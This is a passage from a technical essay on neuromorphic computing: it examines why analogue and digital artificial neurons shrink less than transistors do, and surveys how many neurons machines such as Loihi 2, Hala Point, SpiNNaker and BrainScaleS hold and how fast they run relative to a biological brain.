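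Engineers expected a slowdown like this fairly early. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues projected that two more generations would let chipmakers fit four times as many processors on a chip with the same total power, each about 32% faster, or 15% a generation. Borkar and Chien also assumed 15% a generation for the decade after 2011. The slowdown has lasted through several redesigns of the transistor, and I see little reason to expect the next one to bring back 40% gains.

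### More work at once, but not faster neurons

Computers have still improved greatly since 2004, mostly by doing more things at the same time. Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a machine completes per second, from the time it takes to finish one piece of work. A second checkout doubles the number of customers a supermarket can serve per hour, but each basket still takes as long to scan.

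Heat is a strong reason to prefer throughput. The National Research Council compared Intel's 486 with the Pentium 4, adjusting for the difference in manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about six times faster but used 23 times the power, so each instruction took about four times the energy. For the same power, a chip full of 486s could do nearly four times as much work, if the work could be divided among them.

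Horowitz and colleagues explain the same choice with two circuits that each run at half speed. Together they do as much work as one circuit at full speed, but they can use a lower voltage and so need less energy for each operation. Sharing out the work and collecting the results adds some overhead, but usually not much.

Borkar and Chien give an example in which increasing a chip's throughput makes each task slower. A designer has 150 million transistors for logic, enough for six large processors with a total throughput of 6, or 30 small ones with a total throughput of 13. The difference follows from Pollack's rule, an observation that a processor's speed grows only as the square root of its number of transistors. Each small processor has a fifth of the transistors of a large one and about 45% of its speed. The chip with small processors therefore does more than twice as much work in total,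 but takes more than twice as long to finish any single task.

The work of simulating a brain can be divided easily among many circuits, because billions of neurons are active at once. Extra circuits can therefore hold more neurons. They can also speed up a digital network whose neurons take turns using the same circuits, but only until no neuron has to wait.

The invented chip from earlier had a 1 GHz clock, 1,000 neurons for each arithmetic circuit, and 100 clock steps for each neuron's update, so it ran 10 times faster than biology. With ten times as many circuits for the same number of neurons, each circuit serves 100 neurons and the speed-up is 100. With one circuit per neuron, it is 10,000. After that, more circuits make no difference, because each neuron still needs 100 steps, or 100 nanoseconds, to work through one millisecond of biological time, and it can't start the next millisecond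 until it finishes this one. Designers could split some of those steps, such as adding up the inputs, among several circuits, but others have to happen in order.

Drexler's millionfold speed-up would leave one nanosecond for each of these updates, and the spikes have to reach other neurons in that time too. AMD's best desktop chips run at 5.7 GHz, which is fewer than six clock ticks per nanosecond. An update that took 100 steps would need a 100 GHz clock, about 18 times faster. Reaching that would take about 50 years if clock rates doubled every 12 years, as transistor speed does in TSMC's comparison, but so far they have risen more slowly. A digital design that needed only five steps per update could run at today's clock rates, and an analogue neuron has no clock, so for both of these the design of the neuron matters more than the speed of its transistors.

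## Do artificial neurons shrink when transistors do?

Artificial neurons shrink when transistors do, but often by less. A digital neuron is mostly memory, so it shrinks about as fast as memory does. An analogue neuron contains a capacitor and some deliberately large transistors, and finer printing alone doesn't shrink them. Synapses take up most of the space on many neuromorphic chips, so their size matters more than that of the neurons.

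In their review *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Approaches for the Design of Neuromorphic Processing Systems*, Frenkel, Bol and Indiveri (2021) rate the potential for shrinking as low for analogue circuits and high for digital ones. In their chart of neuron sizes, they convert all the digital designs to the 28 nm node by simple scaling but leave the analogue designs at their original sizes, because engineers have to redesign an analogue neuron for each new process.

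### The parts of an analogue neuron

The most common design is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. *A CMOS–memristor hybrid system for implementing stochastic binary spike timing-dependent plasticity* describes a fairly typical one, which works like this:

1. A transistor copies the current pulses from the synapses into the neuron.
2. A capacitor collects the charge. Its voltage stands for the voltage of a nerve cell.
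3. Another transistor drains a small, constant current from the capacitor, so inputs that arrive far apart don't add up.
4. A comparator checks the voltage against an adjustable threshold.
5. When the voltage crosses the threshold, a feedback circuit sharpens the spike, and another circuit keeps the neuron silent for a moment afterwards.
6. A further circuit makes the neuron fire less readily if it has fired a lot recently.

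According to *Emerging Artificial Neuron Devices for Probabilistic Computing*, a typical silicon neuron has 21 transistors and several capacitors. One simpler version has three transistors, a special diode and a capacitor, but it can't adapt its firing rate as in step 6.

Twenty-one transistors is very few, yet analogue neurons are large. Qiao, Mostafa and colleagues (2015), in *A reconfigurable on-line learning spiking neuromorphic processor*, describe a 180 nm chip with 256 neurons, each about 56 by 16 micrometres, or 918 square micrometres. The circuit diagram has 28 labelled transistors. The whole chip averages one transistor per 4.2 square micrometres, and at that density 28 transistors would take up only about 118 square micrometres. Capacitors and oversized transistors probably take up much of the remaining area.

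### Why the capacitor stays large

A capacitor's capacitance depends on the area of its plates and on the insulator between them, so printing finer lines doesn't automatically let it store more charge per square micrometre.

How much capacitance a neuron needs depends on how slowly it has to run. Mendolia, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems*, give the formula for a widely used leak circuit:

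τ = C · U_T / (κ · I)

Here τ is roughly how long an input's effect on the neuron lasts, C is the capacitance and I is the leak current. U_T is the same 26 millivolts that sets the leakage of a switched-off transistor, and κ, about 0.7 here, describes how well the gate controls the channel. With a capacitance of half a picofarad and a leak of two picoamperes, τ is about 9 milliseconds, which is lifelike. The neuron also has two slower parts, with capacitors of 2 and 8 picofarads, for effects that last about 35 and 143 milliseconds. The whole neuron covers about 3,800 square micrometres at 180 nm, and the capacitors take up most of that area.

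A designer who wants a smaller capacitor and the same τ has to reduce the current. But two picoamperes is already a tiny current, about 12 million electrons per second, and smaller transistors leak more when they are off. If the unwanted leakage is as large as the intended current, the designer no longer controls τ. Moving to a smaller process can therefore require a larger current, and with it a larger capacitor to keep the same τ.

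This is one reason analogue designers have stayed with old processes; another is the low cost of prototypes. *An Asynchronous Mixed-Signal Resonate-and-Fire Neuron* (2025) describes a neuron, again made at 180 nm, that measures 35 by 155 micrometres, or about 5,400 square micrometres. It is that large mainly because of two capacitors of 1.2 picofarads.

The capacitor is a problem mainly for neurons that run at the brain's speed. By the same formula, a neuron running 1,000 times faster could have a capacitor 1,000 times smaller with the same current. But Frenkel and colleagues report that designers of fast analogue chips have generally kept capacitors at a similar size, around one picofarad, and achieved speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times mostly by raising the current.

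The fast neurons are not small either. Mendolia and colleagues list one made at 65 nm that covers 2,352 square micrometres, while a slower neuron based on the same mathematical model, made at 350 nm, covers 913. The fast one may do more, so the comparison is imperfect, but a much finer process clearly doesn't guarantee a smaller neuron. The comparison also suggests that designers could still shrink fast neurons if they made size a priority.

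### Why some of the transistors stay large

Two transistors with the same design never behave exactly alike, even if they are a few micrometres apart. Engineers call this mismatch. IEEE's *Transistor Mismatch* credits the standard rule to Pelgrom and colleagues, who published it in 1989. The typical difference between the threshold voltages of two matching transistors is

σ = A / √(W · L)

where W and L are the width and length of the gate, and A is a constant for the manufacturing process. Random variation therefore grows as one over the square root of the transistor's area. Halving both the width and the length doubles it.

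Most of the variation comes from impurity atoms under the gate, according to *Transistor matching in analog CMOS applications* (1998). The atoms land at random, so a count that averages N typically varies by about √N. If a gate has an average of 10,000 atoms under it, the count varies by about 100, or 1%. A gate with a hundredth of the area has an average of 100 atoms, and the count varies by about 10, or 10%.

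A digital circuit can tolerate much of this variation, since a switch only has to be clearly on or off. Analogue neurons are much more sensitive because they usually run their transistors below the threshold voltage, where the current depends exponentially on the threshold, as *Tunable Low Energy, Compact and High Performance Neuromorphic Circuit* explains. Suppose A is 5 millivolts for a gate of one square micrometre. A gate of 2 by 4 micrometres has a typical error of 1.8 millivolts, which changes the current by about 5%. A gate of 0.2 by 0.2 micrometres has an error of 25 millivolts, enough to double the current.

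Qiao and colleagues therefore made some important transistors very large. The ones that set the leak are 2 micrometres wide and 4 micrometres long, about 22 times the 180 nm length the process is named after. When they fed the same current to all 256 neurons, firing rates varied by only 9.4% on average, which the researchers call extremely small for an analogue chip.

The constant A falls as the insulator under the gate gets thinner, so newer processes allowed somewhat smaller transistors with the same matching. That helped only as long as chipmakers could keep thinning the insulator.

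Raising the current also reduces the effect of mismatch. Mendolia and colleagues simulated 200 copies of their neuron with random differences between the transistors. At picoampere currents, only 75 to 80% of the copies fired steadily, and the frequencies of the ordinary spiking neurons varied by 36%. With all the currents 1,000 times larger, every copy fired and the variation fell to 11%. But larger currents use more power, and they make τ 1,000 times shorter unless the capacitors are larger too. Fast neurons can therefore gain some reliability from larger currents without larger capacitors, but a slow neuron needs a lot of space to be reliable.

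Designers can also tolerate mismatch. *A 22-pJ/spike 73-Mspikes/s 130k-compartment neural array transceiver* reports that a single transistor in the spike-generating circuit is a major source of variation, and that adjusting synapse strengths made the responses of 32 sample neurons match more closely. *A neuromorphic processor with on-chip learning for beyond-CMOS device integration* describes a chip whose designers reduced the mismatch and deliberately kept the rest, because a network can use varied neurons in learning. This fits Boahen's view that brain-like circuits can work despite bad parts. Mismatch therefore seems to be less of an obstacle to small neurons than the capacitor, at least in networks that can learn.

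### From 180 nm to 28 nm

In *Scaling mixed-signal neuromorphic processors to 28 nm FD-SOI technologies*, Qiao and Indiveri (2019) worked out what would happen if they moved an analogue neuron from 180 nm to 28 nm. They compared their design with a 180 nm chip and an earlier 28 nm chip.

| | 180 nm chip | Earlier 28 nm chip | New 28 nm design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron area (µm²) | 1,188 | 64.6 | 20 |
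| Synapse area (µm²) | 128.4 | 13 | 3 |
| Energy to route one spike (pJ) | 360 | 230 | 147 |
| Spikes routed per second | 400 million | 20 million | 1.8 billion |
| Basis | Manufactured | Manufactured | Simulated or estimated |

If every length shrank in proportion to the labels, areas would fall by a factor of (180/28)², or about 41. The neuron's area falls by a factor of 59 and the synapse's by a factor of 43. Both shrink more than proportional scaling would give, which is surprising given the reasons analogue circuits should be hard to shrink.

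The neuron's area of 20 square micrometres excludes its capacitors, which total 0.9 picofarads and need about 50 square micrometres. Qiao and Indiveri propose putting them in the metal layers above the transistors. This is a sensible way to save space, but the capacitors would still cover two and a half times the area of the neuron below them. If 50 square micrometres is the better figure for the neuron, and the 180 nm figure already includes capacitors, the neuron shrinks by a factor of 24 rather than 59.

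The synapse shrinks by the ideal factor because Qiao and Indiveri assumed that its memory would. This is reasonable for memory at these nodes, but it isn't a measurement. Each synapse is 12 bits of a memory that recognises the address tag of the neuron it receives signals from. One bit covered 330 F² at 180 nm, where F is the length in the node's name, and they expected slightly less than 330 F² at 28 nm. Twelve bits therefore cover 128 square micrometres at 180 nm and about 3 at 28 nm.

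Design clearly mattered as well as the process, since the earlier 28 nm chip has neurons three times as large and synapses four times as large. Part of the difference is that the earlier chip's synapses change with use, whereas the area of 3 square micrometres includes no circuit for learning.

The simulated neuron works at 28 nm, but Qiao and Indiveri had to make its sensitive transistors 100 to 500 nm long to control leakage and mismatch. Across 500 simulated copies, the firing rate varied by about 6%. For routing spikes between neurons, they conclude that the smaller process improved speed but not area or power efficiency. Their figures do show the energy per spike falling by a factor of 2.4. However, the supply voltage also fell from 1.8 to 1 volt, which alone should cut the energy by a factor of about 3.2.

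Mendolia and colleagues were more cautious several years later, warning that moving to a smaller process would "not necessarily result in proportional area reduction", because mismatch and noise set the size of the transistors, and capacitors don't get proportionally denser. Their neuron has much larger capacitors than Qiao and Indiveri's, so both groups can be right about their own designs. *Emerging 2D Materials for Beyond von Neumann Computing* (2026) still describes conventional integrate-and-fire neurons, including those made at 22 nm, as having a sizable footprint.

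### Using a clock to keep the capacitor small

The earlier 28 nm chip in the table avoids the large capacitor by replacing the tiny continuous leak with small packets of charge that switches move at regular intervals (Mayr, Partzsch and colleagues, 2014, *A Biological-Realtime Neuromorphic System in 28 nm CMOS*).

Each neuron has a 75-femtofarad capacitor and a smaller one of 5 femtofarads for the leak. At each leak step, the circuit empties the small capacitor and connects it to the large one. The charge spreads over both, and the voltage falls to 75/80, or about 94%, of its previous value. If this happens every 0.65 milliseconds, the voltage decays with a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds. The designer can raise τ to 100 milliseconds by making the steps ten times less frequent, without changing the capacitors.

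The timing now comes from a digital clock, so it no longer requires picoampere currents. The switches can still leak between steps, so Mayr's group added a midpoint to each switch and held it near the capacitor's voltage, which leaves little voltage to drive a leak. The neurons also share an amplifier and a comparator, which cycle through all 64 neurons every 0.62 milliseconds. With a faster clock, the same chip can run up to 100 times faster than biology. Above that speed, the low-leakage switches have too much resistance to move the charge in time.

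Mayr and colleagues say that their design takes full advantage of the smaller process, citing their 13-square-micrometre synapse against one of 4,495 square micrometres made at 800 nm. Their synapse is 346 times smaller, but a full shrink from 800 to 28 nm would make it 816 times smaller, so it is more than twice the ideal size. The two synapses also have different circuits. The result is still very good for an analogue design, and it shows that engineers can avoid much of the capacitor problem by changing how the neuron keeps time. But the neurons now use shared circuits in turn, much as digital ones do.

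### Loihi and Loihi 2

Digital neurons should shrink more easily, because they have no analogue capacitor and tolerate mismatch. Nair, Shen and Smith (2020), in *Direct CMOS Implementation of Neuromorphic Temporal Neural Networks for Sensory Processing*, designed a digital network of 128 million transistors and projected that its area would fall from 32.61 square millimetres at 45 nm to 1.54 at 7 nm. That is a factor of 21, about half the 41 expected from squaring the ratio of 45 to 7. They calculated the areas by dividing the number of transistors by the density of each process, which assumes that digital neurons shrink exactly as transistors do.

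Intel's two generations of a digital neuromorphic chip allow a comparison between real products of the same laboratory. The figures come from Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, and the exact neuron counts from WikiChip's *Loihi 2*.

| | Loihi | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Intel 14 nm | Intel 4 |
| Chip area | 60 mm² | 31 mm² |
| Transistors | 2.1 billion | 2.3 billion |
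| Maximum neurons | 131,072 | 1,048,576 |
| Maximum synapses | 128 million | 120 million |
| Memory per core | 208 KB, fixed allocation | 192 KB, flexible allocation |

Compared with the first Loihi chip, Loihi 2 has eight times as many neurons in half the area, so neurons per square millimetre rose about 15-fold. Transistors per square millimetre rose only 2.1-fold, and synapses 1.8-fold.

The extra neurons come mainly from a better use of memory. Each chip has 128 cores, and every core in Loihi had separate memories for different jobs, with 24 bytes set aside for each of its 1,024 neurons. A network that needed more neurons and fewer synapses couldn't use the spare synapse memory for neurons. Loihi 2 lets each core divide its memory as the network requires, and a common type of neuron needs only a quarter as much memory as it did in Loihi. If that means 6 bytes, then eight times as many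 neurons (8,192 per core) take up only twice the memory (48 kilobytes instead of 24).

Synapses gained much less. Loihi 2 can use up to 128 kilobytes of each core for them, or about 134 million bits on the whole chip, which leaves only about one bit per synapse at the maximum of 120 million. Intel's compression methods can store a repeated pattern of connections once and generate random connections from a single starting number, which increases the effective number of synapses up to 80-fold. These methods work when the connections follow a rule, so they would be of little use in a copy of a particular brain, where each synapse has its own history.

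The neuron count is also misleading for building something like a brain. With every neuron in use, Loihi 2 has about 114 synapses per neuron, while the brain has more than a thousand. At the brain's ratio, Loihi 2's 120 million synapses could support about 103,000 neurons, slightly fewer than the 110,000 that Loihi's could. This removes nearly all of the eightfold gain, although Loihi 2 is still about half the size.

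Designers can save more space by letting many neurons take turns on one circuit, which Frenkel and colleagues estimate cuts the area by a factor of 10 to 1,000. This makes the neurons slower, but they say the loss usually doesn't matter unless the designer wants more than about a tenfold speed-up. Drexler's artificial brain would need a millionfold speed-up, so it couldn't save much space this way.

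### How much silicon a brain would need

Qiao and Indiveri's circuit areas give a simple estimate of the silicon needed for a whole brain. At 20 square micrometres each, 86 billion neurons need about 1.7 square metres, or 4.3 including capacitors. At 3 square micrometres each, 10^14 synapses need 300 square metres, a little more than the area of a tennis court.

The total size therefore depends almost entirely on the synapses, since shrinking the neurons to nothing would reduce it by less than 2%. Synapses already dominate small chips. On Qiao and colleagues' 180 nm chip, the two synapse arrays cover about 65% of the area and the neurons less than 0.5%. In Nair and colleagues' digital design, the neuron body accounts for about 10% of the logic gates, the synapses for almost 50%, and the circuits that let the synapses learn for 40%.

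The estimate of 300 square metres depends heavily on what a synapse has to do:

| Type of synapse | Area of each (µm²) | Silicon for 10^14 (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayr and colleagues, 28 nm, learns | 13 | 1,300 |
| Nair and colleagues, projected to 7 nm, 3 bits, learns | 4.9 | 490 |
| Qiao and Indiveri, 28 nm estimate, 12-bit tag | 3 | 300 |
| Twelve bits of SRAM at TSMC's N2 density | 0.31 | 31 |
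| Loihi 2, whole chip divided by its synapses, about one bit | 0.26 | 26 |

The figures for Nair's design and Loihi 2 include the neurons, while the SRAM figure covers only storage. The smallest estimates are probably too low for a real brain, because a 12-bit tag can distinguish only 4,096 neurons, and identifying one among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Most connections are local, so designers can reuse short tags in different parts of a machine, but the long connections then need extra memory elsewhere.

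Learning adds more area. Frenkel and colleagues explain that some learning rules read the memory by column as well as by row, so designers can't use the standard SRAM cells that chipmakers have made as small as possible. To save space, designers often leave out learning or move the synapses to a separate memory chip, which takes more time and energy.

To fit 300 square metres of circuits into the volume of a human brain, engineers would have to stack them in layers about 4.5 micrometres thick, including the silicon, wiring and any cooling. Making the circuits ten times smaller would help a great deal, but for digital synapses that depends on shrinking the memory. If SRAM density doubles every nine years, as TSMC's plans from N2 to A14 imply, a tenfold gain would take 30 years. At the slower pace of SRAM shrinkage since 2020, it would take 86 years.

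## How many neurons existing machines hold, and how fast they run

The largest neuromorphic machine has just over two billion neurons, or 2 to 3% of the number in a human brain. The fastest runs 10,000 times faster than biology, but it has only about 200,000 neurons. No machine comes close to both figures. Most of the growth in neuron numbers since 2014 has come from using more chips, and the fastest machine uses a manufacturing process from 1999.

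### The record since 1991

| Machine | Year | Process | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Speed-up over biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon retina | 1991 | – | A few thousand pixels | Fixed wiring | – | 1 |
| Neurogrid | 2014 | 180 nm | 1 million | Billions | 3 W | 1 |
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 28 nm | 1 million | 268 million | 0.07 W | 1 |
| BrainScaleS-1, one wafer | 2016 | 180 nm | 200,000 | 43 million | Up to 2 kW | 10,000 |
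| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 130 nm | About 1 billion | About 1 trillion | About 100 kW | 1 |
| Pohoiki Springs | 2020 | Intel 14 nm | 100 million | 98 billion | Under 500 W | Not given |
| Hala Point | 2024 | Intel 4 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2.6 kW | 20, or up to 200 with fewer neurons |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | 22 nm | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | 2 kW | Not given |
| DarwinWafer | 2025 | 22 nm | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 100 W | Not given |
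| BrainScaleS-2, one full case | 2025 | 65 nm | 12,000 | 3 million | Over 400 W | 1,000 |
| JUBIS (SpiNNaker2) | 2026 | 22 nm | Depends on the program | Depends on the program | Not given | Depends on the program |

Most of these are maximum figures from the builders, who don't all count neurons in the same way. Mead's silicon retina is included as a starting point. It responded in real time, but nobody could load a different network into it. Neurogrid and TrueNorth could run many networks. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) lists about 64,000 neurons for each of Neurogrid's 16 chips and 256 for each of TrueNorth's 4,096 cores.

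SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, is a borderline case of neuromorphic hardware, because its neurons are programs running on small general-purpose processors. It counts as neuromorphic mainly because of the network that carries spikes between them. According to *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024), it has 1,036,800 processor cores and room for roughly a billion neurons, or about a thousand per core, depending on how complicated the neurons are.

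Intel built Pohoiki Springs from 768 Loihi chips, and later built Hala Point from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Hala Point is the size of a microwave oven and went to Sandia National Laboratories in the US. The largest machine by neuron count is Darwin Monkey, which has 15 servers with 64 Darwin3 chips each, according to Zhejiang University's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025). Its synapse count comes from insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025).

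The newest large machine is JUBIS, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that it has 656,640 cores. A SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 cores, so JUBIS has 4,320 chips. This is far short of the full SpiNNaker2 machine described in *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), which would have 10 million cores on 70,000 chips. The company behind JUBIS, Sparxity (formerly SpiNNcloud), now promotes the machine for solving equations, optimisation and machine learning, so simulating a brain is only one possible use.

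Another result from 2026 is a Peking University chip for modelling brain structures. The figure in the title of Chik (2026), *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, compares the chip with a graphics processor, so it doesn't measure the chip's speed relative to a biological brain.

### Why more neurons usually means a slower network

A digital core updates its neurons one at a time, so the more neurons it has, the slower it runs. Ma and colleagues give enough detail about Darwin3 to calculate its maximum speed. Each core can have up to 4,096 neurons, and a simple neuron takes four clock cycles to update. Updating a full core therefore takes 16,384 cycles, or 49 microseconds at its 333 MHz clock rate. If each round of updates represents one millisecond of biological time, the network can run at up to about 20 times biological speed. With 410 neurons per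 core, the limit is about 200 times.

Those are upper limits, because a core also has to process the spikes that arrive. They happen to match Intel's figures for Hala Point, which runs its full 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a brain and smaller networks up to 200 times faster. Intel doesn't say how small those networks are. If speed is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, the machine would run about 115 million neurons at 200 times the speed of a brain, or 820 per core instead of 8,192.

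Slowing Hala Point down would not let it simulate more neurons. At the brain's pace, it would have time to update 23 billion, but its memory has room for only 1.15 billion.

SpiNNaker's designers fixed its speed. Mayr (2019), in *SpiNNaker 2*, explains that each core usually simulates its neurons in one-millisecond steps and exchanges spikes with other cores once per step, so the network keeps pace with real nerve cells. With faster processors, each core can simulate more neurons, or more complicated ones, at the same speed.

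Speed also depends on how active the neurons are. *Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware* (2026) measured a network of 500 neurons on SpiNNaker2 and found that the time for each step rose in proportion to the number of spikes. Each step took well under a millisecond in all the tested settings, but a busier network, or one with more connections, would get closer to that limit.

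Adding cores can restore the speed, up to a point. In *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), researchers ran an engineering calculation on a 32-chip Loihi 2 machine. At first, doubling the number of cores nearly halved the running time. Eventually, most of the time went to communication and to work that the cores could not share, so adding more cores stopped helping.

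### How BrainScaleS gets its speed

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, uses analogue neurons. They all work at once, so a large network runs as fast as a small one.

The neurons run fast partly because the engineers wanted them to be accurate. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that they ran the transistors above the threshold voltage to improve precision, which requires currents too large for the neurons to run as slowly as the brain's. The high speed also allows a denser layout, according to *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026).

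The first version, BrainScaleS-1, has 384 chips on an uncut wafer 20 cm across. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) used it to run a model of a small piece of cortex through more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes. Afterwards, the model's firing rates were still similar to those in a conventional simulation.

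But the researchers had to cut the network from the original model's 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses. One reason is that each neuron circuit has only 224 inputs. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes how users can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron with 14,336 inputs. Each chip has 512 circuits, so it can hold only eight neurons of that size, and the whole wafer can hold about 3,000. Having more neurons on BrainScaleS therefore means having fewer connections for each, whereas on a digital machine it means running more slowly.

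The speed-up also excludes setup time. Ten seconds of biological activity takes one millisecond on the wafer, but changing the settings and running the experiment takes about ten seconds in all, so only long runs get the full speed-up.

Counting the signals that arrive at synapses each second is a fairer way to compare machines of different sizes. Schmidt and colleagues put BrainScaleS-1 at 162 billion signals per second and SpiNNaker at 0.9 billion. A system built from FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, reached 19 billion while running the cortex model about 20 times faster than biology. BrainScaleS-1 has 500 times the speed-up of the FPGA system but handles only about nine times as many signals per second, because its network is much smaller.

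BrainScaleS-2 moved from a 180 nm process to a 65 nm one, and its speed-up fell from 10,000 to 1,000. This is good evidence that smaller transistors don't automatically make an artificial neuron faster. Each chip still has 512 neurons, and the number of synapses rose by only 14%. Heinemann and Schemmel (2026), in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, write that the analogue part does not benefit from newer processes the way the digital processor beside it can. They plan to build a larger machine by connecting more chips.

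Connecting chips creates a new problem for a fast machine, because delays between them don't shrink when the neurons speed up. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, measured how long a spike takes to go from one chip to another in a four-chip prototype. The answer was 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds. The last column of this table shows how long 1.3 microseconds would seem to the simulated network:

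| Speed-up | Biological time that passes in 1.3 microseconds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 13 milliseconds |
| 1 million | 1.3 seconds |

At a speed-up of 1,000, the delay is acceptable because real neurons typically respond to their inputs over about ten milliseconds. At 10,000, it would disrupt any network that depends on precise timing, and it would rule out Drexler's millionfold speed-up. Heinemann and Schemmel's planned direct links would cut the delay to 16 nanoseconds per step between neighbouring chips, according to their simulations. At a millionfold speed-up, even one such step would take 16 milliseconds of biological time.

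### Smaller circuits or more chips?

A machine's neuron count is its silicon area multiplied by the number of neurons per square millimetre. Ma and colleagues list the chip areas, so the two factors can be separated.

| Comparison | Neurons | Silicon area | Neurons per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (2014) to Darwin Monkey (2025) | × 2,200 | × 800 | × 2.7 |
| TrueNorth (2014) to Hala Point (2024) | × 1,100 | × 83 | × 13 |
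| Pohoiki Springs (2020) to Hala Point (2024) | × 11 | × 0.8 | × 15 |

Darwin Monkey holds more neurons than TrueNorth almost entirely because it has 960 chips. Hala Point has 83 times as much silicon as TrueNorth and 13 times as many neurons per unit area. Smaller transistors explain only part of that higher density. TrueNorth has 5.4 billion transistors on 430 square millimetres, and Loihi 2, the chip used in Hala Point, has about six times as many per square millimetre. The remaining factor of about two comes from fitting more neurons into the same number of transistors.

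The first two comparisons start from a single chip, which favours the explanation that growth came from adding chips. The last one avoids this bias by comparing two complete machines, and its gain comes entirely from higher neuron density. But most of that gain came from Loihi 2's more flexible use of memory, and transistor density only doubled.

Synapse counts are easier to compare because memory allocation affects them less. From TrueNorth to Hala Point, the number of synapses rose about 480-fold, the product of an 83-fold increase in silicon area and a 5.7-fold increase in synapses per square millimetre. The second factor nearly matches the gain in transistor density. Shrinking the circuits therefore raised the number of synapses about as much as could be expected, but adding chips raised it far more.

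Shrinking circuits has reduced the size of the machines more than it has increased the number of neurons they hold. SpiNNaker's 57,600 chips contain about 5.9 square metres of silicon. Hala Point holds slightly more neurons on 0.036 square metres, about 1/160 of the area, and uses about a fortieth of the power. The comparison overstates Hala Point's advantage, since SpiNNaker can have about eight times as many synapses and its processors can run almost any kind of neuron. Even so, it is the best evidence on record that brain-like hardware becomes more compact as circuits shrink.

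### Matching a human brain with Hala Points

A Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons, so about 75 of them would match the brain's 86 billion and use up to 195 kilowatts. But together they would have fewer than 10 trillion synapses, less than a tenth of the brain's 100 trillion.

Matching the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which have 128 billion each. Together they would contain 900,000 chips and use up to 2 megawatts, about 100,000 times as much power as a brain. They would run 20 times faster than a brain only if spikes could travel between the machines quickly enough. Even within one Hala Point, the cores can exchange 3.5 petabytes per second in total, but the links between chips can carry only 5 terabytes per second, 700 times less.

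Chip designers are trying to improve those links. In *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe bonding 64 Darwin3 chips onto a single silicon wafer that contains the wiring between them. They argue that ordinary circuit boards make communication between chips several orders of magnitude worse in speed, capacity and energy use.

The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point “Supercomputer”* estimates that a machine with 100 billion Loihi 2 neurons would fill 25 racks and take up 19,350 times as much space as a brain. It also estimates that the machine would shrink to the brain's size in 34 years if chip density doubled every two years. But a factor of 19,350 is about 14 doublings, which would take about 28 years, not 34. At the 11-year doubling time implied by TSMC's plans, it would take more than 150 years. Engineers could shorten that time by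 packing the chips more tightly, since much of the space in a rack is not silicon.

### What counts as a neuron in these totals

The neurons in these totals are much simpler than real ones. In the simplest common model, each step of the calculation is

v(t+1) = p₀ · v(t) + p₁ · I(t+1) + c₀

Here v is the neuron's voltage, I is the input from its synapses, and p₀, p₁ and c₀ are constants. Updating the neuron takes only two multiplications and two additions, so Darwin3 can do it in four cycles. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes how charged atoms cross a nerve cell's membrane, needs four linked differential equations for a single patch of membrane. A detailed model of a whole neuron divides the neuron's branches into many such patches.

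Digital machines can run more complicated neurons, but each neuron then takes longer to update. BrainScaleS-1 has a somewhat richer neuron model built into its circuits, so the added detail doesn't slow it down, but its users can't replace that model with a very different one.

Comparisons with animals are easy to misread. Intel says Hala Point has roughly as many neurons as an owl's brain but isn't intended for modelling brains. Zhejiang University calls Darwin Monkey's neuron count close to a macaque's, although a macaque has about six billion neurons. Zhu and colleagues ran a "mouse brain" of 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses on 32 chips, but a real mouse has around 70 million neurons. They checked the model by comparing its pattern of connections with the biological one and found a correlation of 0.645, but this comparison doesn't test whether the model behaves like a mouse's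 brain.

The connections in a real brain can also fill a chip long before it reaches its advertised number of neurons. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, loaded the mapped connections of an adult fruit fly's brain onto twelve Loihi 2 chips. Twelve chips should have room for about 12 million neurons and 1.4 billion synapses, but the fly's brain needed all of them for 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The main difficulty was the limited memory for each neuron's incoming and outgoing connections. The simulation was still orders of magnitude faster than one on conventional hardware, and the speed advantage grew when fewer neurons were active.

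If a simulated human brain used the chips just as inefficiently, its 100 trillion synapses would need 24 million chips, or about 21,000 Hala Points drawing 54 megawatts. This estimate is very rough because it scales up a first attempt that used a different animal's wiring. Better use of memory could probably reduce it a great deal. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fruit-fly network of 166,700 neurons onto a single FPGA.

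## Could a single nanoscale device serve as a neuron or synapse?

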